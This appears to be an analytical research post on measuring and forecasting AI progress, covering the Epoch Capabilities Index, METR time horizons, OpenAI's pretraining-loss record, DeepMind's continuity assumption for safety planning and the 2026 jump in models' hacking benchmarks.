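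The time-horizon part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. The best horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 to 30 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost entirely within that range. So the sixfold increase over those 19 months took little improvement, while the rise to nearly five hours by November 2025 took much more. The speed-up after 2024 should therefore look larger when measured by Fithian's difficulty estimates than by task length.

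Looking at each company separately, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's best models gained about 2 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, jumped, and then gained about 16 a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's best models gained 11 points a year until June 2024 and 13 a year from then until September 2025.

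The main explanation can't be that the index stretches capability above a certain level, because every company's line should then have bent upwards at that level. Claude models' scores rose from 130 to 147, through the range in which OpenAI had sped up, at almost their old pace. The index may instead be tilted towards reasoning, which would favour whichever company had reasoning models first.

But Anthropic's progress was also less even than its average suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounts for 7.5 of those 17 points, and progress was slower over the next seven months. Three companies gained about 7 points each, one of them within a month and on the same pretraining, so the jump is hard to dismiss. The choice of benchmarks probably affects how large it looks. It may also make the jump look more general than it was, since a gain in mathematics and coding moves the index more than an equal gain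 in skills that few benchmarks test.

### Anthropic's later speed-up

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI. METR analysed it in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably drove much of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence for this.

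Epoch AI's public scores show a similar change. Claude models gained 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then 22 points a year, 1.8 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Such ratios depend heavily on where the bend is placed. Anthropic's calculation for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, gave ratios from 1.86 to 4.28 for different bends. In the public scores, moving the bend from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7, in April 2026, raises the later pace to 44 points a year and the ratio to 3.4, because the remaining eight weeks contain one release with a very large jump in score. As in the example of the 5-point step, a jump can greatly change the measured pace when the window is short.

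dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with this in mind. METR had argued against a jump alone. But a jump when Anthropic introduced the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the points quite well. METR could publish very little of the underlying data, so outsiders can't do much more than compare lines on the graph.

The cause is also in dispute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. If AI coding assistants had started a new acceleration, the record for the whole industry should have sped up twice, in 2024 and again in 2025, but it sped up only once. Each company sped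 up once, by roughly a factor of two, at different times.

That argument fits the scores up to the summer of 2026. Fable 5 scored only half a point above the trend line that had held since September 2024, so until then Anthropic had caught up with the trend but had not changed its slope.

### The scores of November 2026

The next records are harder to fit into the old trend. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same. Extending Epoch AI's trend line from the models up to June gives 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% band from 164.5 to 174.1. The new scores are about 6 points above the line, or five months ahead of it, and at the upper edge of the band.

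GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, within a point of the trend line. The record then rose about 8 points in roughly ten weeks, while the trend predicted fewer than 3. That rise was about as large as the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini and took less time.

Having two models from different companies makes a fluke in one model's results less likely, but the scale is still a source of doubt. The further a model is above GPT-5's 150, the more its score depends on a few hard benchmarks. An error in those benchmarks would raise both scores. The 174 also comes from a later fit than the trend line, and the usual shift of a point or two between fits could put both models comfortably inside the band.

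Whether the November change was a step or a faster trend should become clear fairly soon. If it was a step, new record models would stay about 6 points above the old trend line. If the pace has instead doubled, they would be about 13 points above it by May 2027.

### A check that uses no benchmarks

Researchers can measure progress without choosing benchmarks by using pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text it has not seen. They often report it as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token, or as the logarithm of perplexity.

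In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of log-perplexity for the first time, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most of what a model can do comes from its general ability to predict, and that later methods mainly harness that ability. Two days later Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means perplexity fell by about 2% a year before February 2026 and 14% a year afterwards.

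The ECI shows nothing like this in the same months. In Epoch AI's September fit, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, was 0.9 points below the trend line. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, was 0.3 points above it, GPT-5.5 Pro in April was 1.6 above, and GPT-5.6 Sol in July was 2 below.

The ECI can also speed up when loss does not. Its pace roughly doubled in 2024, while loss kept falling at a steady rate. GPT-4o and o3, for example, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. This happens after pretraining, so it doesn't affect pretraining loss (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

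The loss record can't confirm or refute the 2024 step, because it leaves out the kind of training that most likely caused it. It does show that the composite can stay on trend for months after a large break in one part of AI development.

METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model that predicts text better but gains less from long reasoning could have a much lower loss and an ordinary benchmark score. This could explain why the trend broke in the loss data but not in the ECI or in the MCI, a capability measure that Kinniment and colleagues used in METR's November update. METR describes its note on the hypothesis as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

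The break in the loss may be due to timing. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of ordinary research to a new model at once, in about March 2026. Larger training runs followed within months. On this account, the underlying research progressed fairly evenly, and the jump came from one company's release schedule.

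gw's account concerns the loss, but it also suggests how the composite could have stayed so straight. If reinforcement learning supplied most of OpenAI's gains while its pretraining was held up, and better pretraining took over in 2026, two very uneven sources of progress would have added up to a steady one. Testing this would require loss figures from other companies, measured on the same text. Kaplan has published Anthropic's curve, but OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

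## Can forecasts and safety plans rest on a smooth composite?

People who forecast AI progress or plan for its dangers usually care about particular skills, such as proving research-level theorems or breaking into a company's network. A smooth index helps them only if they can use it to predict those skills.

### From the index to a benchmark score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares two ways of predicting a benchmark score. A one-step forecast fits a curve to past scores plotted against release date or the computing power used in training. A two-step forecast first predicts a general measure of capability, then uses that measure to predict the score.

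The ECI can serve as the general measure. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and scored 1% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, while GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and scored 25%. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope of 0.175 and a difficulty of 156.3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so at 14 points a year a leading model in August 2026 should have an ECI of about 164. Its expected score is then

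σ(0.175 × (164 − 156.3)) = σ(1.35) ≈ 79%

If the ECI turned out 3 points below the trend, the expected score would be 70%, and if it turned out 5 points above, the expected score would be 90%. That forecast is usable if the curve is right and the model is typical for its ECI, but many models aren't. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 mini both have an ECI of 144, for which the curve gives 11%, but o3 scored 10% and GPT-5 mini scored 20%.

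Ho and colleagues checked how well their index reproduces the benchmark scores it was fitted to. The average R² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Some of the errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the predictions were too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, Gemini models scored above their predictions and several Claude models scored below theirs. For benchmarks like these, Ho and colleagues suggest that it may be better to extrapolate the benchmark's own scores than to use the index.

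### Before the rise begins

The method is weakest on tasks that models still mostly fail, which is where people would most like to use it. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 150 and scores 2% on a new benchmark. If the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI, its difficulty is about 169, and models should reach 50% in 16 months. If it is as gentle as WeirdML, its difficulty is about 199, and the same rise should take three and a half years. The 2% score is equally consistent with both cases. A score of zero is even less useful, since it sets only a rough lower limit on the difficulty.

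More low scores help less than one might hope. Epoch AI has OTIS Mock AIME scores for 22 models released before September 2024, none of them above 10%. A logistic curve fitted to the log-odds of those scores has a slope of 0.13 and a difficulty of 149. The table compares its predictions with what later models scored:

| Model | ECI | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 136.8 | 16% | 47% |
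| o1 (December 2024) | 140.8 | 25% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 53% | 87% |

These predictions use each model's actual ECI, so a perfect forecast of the index would not have prevented the errors. Models reached 50% at an ECI of about 138, so the fitted difficulty is about 11 points too high, equivalent to nine months of progress at the recent pace. Ho and colleagues suspected that their own fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Reasoning models are unusually good at competition mathematics, which explains part of the gap, but GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model and still scored 38% where the curve predicts 16%.

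The index itself was easier to forecast. Ho and colleagues extended its trend forward from the start of September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, and the projection was only slightly below the capabilities that models reached over the following year.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, a summary of Owen's work, similarly finds that forecasts from computing power work fairly well once models have made some progress on a benchmark, but that forecasters can't use data from poorly performing models to predict a steep rise far ahead. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that, for tasks AI can't yet do at all, forecasters do better with arguments that don't start from current performance, such as reasoning from evolution about which human abilities will be hard to automate. These arguments are much vaguer than a fitted curve,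 but a precise curve that gets a task's difficulty wrong isn't obviously better.

### Does a task's last gain predict its next one?

If some tasks were easier for AI than others, one could forecast without the index by picking the tasks that had improved most recently. In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, Alyssa Vance (2022) tested this using published scores for language models of different sizes, comparing each task's gain from one model size to the next with its gain at the following step.

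In DeepMind's Gopher models, tasks that had improved a lot between a small model and the 7-billion-parameter one improved no more than other tasks between 7 billion and 280 billion. This was true of both BIG-bench tasks and individual MMLU subjects. Gains on Gopher also did not predict gains on Chinchilla, DeepMind's next model. For Google's PaLM, a task's gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters accounted for 4% of the variation in its gain from 62 to 540 billion.

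Commenters first blamed noise. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, and the smaller models were close to guessing. Vance replied that noise should make the correlation between the two gains negative. An unlucky score at the middle size makes the first gain look too small and the second too large. If every task has the same true gains and all three scores have independent errors of equal size, the correlation is −0.5. Vance did find a negative correlation among the smallest Gopher models, where there was little real improvement to measure.

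One commenter used this reply to argue that a task's recent gain probably does carry some information. If noise pushes the correlation below zero but the measured value is about zero, something else must be raising it. Vance had considered that the two effects might cancel but thought this unlikely to happen every time.

Another commenter offered what seems the best explanation, that scores on each task follow a steep S-curve which begins at an unpredictable model size. The larger Gopher model has 40 times as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter one, so a task's score can easily make most of its rise in that single step. A score that hasn't moved may be about to rise or may stay flat, and one that has just risen may have little left to gain. Only tasks whose scores rise in both steps produce a positive correlation. Converting the scores to log-odds, which stretches the ends of the curves,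 left the Gopher correlation at zero. Another commenter thought the PaLM gains looked positively related after the same conversion.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of tasks suggests. A critic pointed out that comparing 62 tasks across the same few models is closer to one observation than to 62, because any peculiarity of those models can affect all the tasks. In its summary, Epoch AI makes the same criticism of early studies with few models, and says that longer series show significant but imperfect predictability. Vance's result still supports a narrower claim than the title, and it matters for anyone who bases forecasts on a composite. The average gain can be quite steady while the tasks that contribute to it keep changing.

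### A safety plan that assumes continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan explicitly relies on progress being fairly smooth. Shah and colleagues call this assumption approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities improve without large jumps as computing power, research effort and data increase. The assumption does not limit how fast capabilities improve over time. If AI systems took over AI research and progress became ten times faster, it could still hold, because research effort would have grown too.

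The assumption lets the company prepare for the capabilities that the next few rounds of scaling could bring, and test its methods on each new model. Without it, safety measures would have to work for a system of any ability that could arrive at any time.

Shah and colleagues can tolerate a sudden gain in a skill if models don't go from incapable to reliable in one step, and if such gains are rare enough to deal with one at a time. They also want jumps to be confined to narrow skills, because a jump across many tasks is harder to contain. A model that suddenly becomes good at one thing will probably still fail at the rest of a complicated plan.

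Much of their evidence against broad jumps comes from composites. They cite Owen's and Gadre's forecasts of average scores, and Ruan and colleagues' finding that the main component of benchmark scores rises smoothly with computing power over five orders of magnitude. They grant that single tasks are often unpredictable even when the average isn't. They also grant that smooth rises under partial-credit scoring may reflect hindsight, since people usually choose that scoring after they have seen the jump. Finally, they worry that someone outside the company could find a new way to get more out of a model already in wide use, which would give everyone untested capabilities at once.

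The other support for continuity is a general argument about research. Thousands of people work on many separate subproblems in AI. If progress on one subproblem can substitute for progress on another, the overall gain is a sum of many partly independent contributions, so it is smoother for the same reason that an average of benchmarks is. When the subproblems depend on each other, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks, which limits the overall gain.

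The bottleneck argument is reassuring only while there are several bottlenecks. Suppose an attack has four stages that must all succeed. If a model succeeds at three of them 90% of the time and at the fourth 10% of the time, the whole attack works about 7% of the time (0.9³ × 0.1). Improving only the fourth stage to 90% raises the attack's success rate to 66%. On a composite, this would look like a gain in one narrow skill, the kind of gain Shah and colleagues consider easier to handle.

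### The jump that may not average away

A similar doubt came up in the discussion around a long argument between Paul Christiano, who expected AI progress to be fairly continuous, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected sharper breaks. One participant in that discussion asked why the jumps from inventing new algorithms should be small enough to disappear in an aggregate, and gave sorting as an example. Simple methods take about n² steps to sort n items, while merge sort takes about n log₂ n, which is some 50,000 times fewer for a million items. If one idea of that kind made the difference between ordinary and transformative AI, the aggregate would include no other jump of comparable size to average it with.

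The reply was that such leaps are rare on problems people care about. As a rough guess, big jumps account for 10% of progress on a logarithmic scale, and fairly smooth improvement accounts for the rest. The questioner conceded that performance is usually more continuous than ideas are, because turning an idea into results takes money and further work. This concession doesn't settle how good the first workable version of a decisive idea would be.

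A comment in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* makes the practical complaint through an imaginary conversation with a forecaster. The forecaster can extrapolate perplexity as far as anyone likes, but has no idea which abilities will appear next or at what model size few-shot learning (picking up a task from a handful of examples) should have emerged.

### Cyberattack skill in 2026

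Computer hacking is the clearest recent test of whether a dangerous skill can advance faster than a general index. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and claimed a leap in finding software flaws and in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. It limited access to partners in Project Glasswing, an effort costing over $100 million to secure important software.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

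The general index moved much less. GPT-5.5 was about a point below the trend, or roughly a month behind. The best comparison for the Mythos family is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic says is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 with different safeguards. Fable 5's ECI in June was half a point above the trend, or two weeks ahead. Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview was two months earlier, so it was probably at least five months ahead of the cyber trend. Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its score on the general index, but hardly enough to explain that difference.

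The general index didn't show the difference because it leaves out many of the tests in the cyber index, as Epoch AI explains.

Anthropic's own general scores did rise quickly. *Over eight months of progress in two* uses these scores to estimate that the company made about half a year's normal progress in two months, but much of that gain was Anthropic catching up with the industry. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Mythos was on trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but that its hacking skill had crossed a frightening threshold. Both can be true, since steady progress will eventually cross any threshold.

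The size of the cyber jump is open to dispute. *How good is Mythos?* notes that Mythos Preview's scores on two tests, CyberGym and CTI-REALM, fell almost exactly on their trend lines. On CyberGym, it beat GPT-5.5 by only 83.1% to 81.8%, but Epoch AI suspects that this test is nearly saturated. CTI-REALM tests defence rather than attack, and Epoch AI's score for it comes from an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one partners received. The newer tests ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which were not yet saturated, showed a large difference.

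The jump was also narrower than "hacking" suggests. The clear advance was in writing exploits, since earlier models were already good at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but these organisations were also spending far more on the search. An attacker needs to both find flaws and exploit them, so this looks a good deal like the example with one weak stage, though no benchmark measures the whole chain against a defended network.

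The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a time horizon like METR's, but for hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. That improvement came between two versions of one model, so a chart with one point per release could have missed it.

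By the standards of Shah and colleagues, this was a tolerable surprise because it was narrow and 3 successes in 10 is not reliable. The response still took substantial resources, and it depended on Anthropic and outside testers measuring hacking directly. Developers who waited for the general index to jump would have had no warning. One case can't show how often this happens, and people studied this skill closely partly because it had jumped.

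### Tracking milestones

Lizka would rather track specific milestones than combine them into one number. Evaluators would record whether a model can do a specified task yet, and show how much models have improved by comparing samples of their work side by side. On this view, benchmarks are still useful as collections of test cases, but nobody should extrapolate their trends or read much into a ten-point gain.

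Hacking tests already work partly in this way. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine and scores it on a ladder of 16 capabilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker chooses. Readers learn more about the danger from a model reaching the top rung than from its cyber ECI, and the lower rungs show whether models are getting closer. A single yes-or-no milestone would hide that progress, as all-or-nothing scoring does.

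Lizka also suggests dividing a critical ability into fairly independent sub-skills and counting how many of them models have acquired. If models gained seven of ten sub-skills at random times over 21 months, they should gain the other three in roughly another nine months, even if nobody knows which will come last. The estimate fails if the remaining skills are systematically harder or if one advance supplies all three at once. It also fails if the list is incomplete, which is hard to rule out for something no model has done.

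One commenter on Lizka's essay suggested that straight lines tend to stay straight even on an arbitrary scale, and asked whether there was a counterexample. The challenge is fair, because preparing for a milestone takes time and planners need to estimate when it will be reached. Shah and colleagues would set a threshold score on a test of each dangerous capability, then use forecasts of when models will reach it to decide how soon protections must be ready.

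AISI's figures show how much room for error such a schedule needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could do hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes with 80% reliability. Reaching eight-hour tasks would require task length to double almost five times, which would take more than three years at the pace AISI estimated in November 2025 and nearly two years at the pace it estimated in February 2026. Mythos Preview, which arrived in April 2026, succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. A defence timed to either forecast would have been more than a year late, although six tasks are very few and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released.
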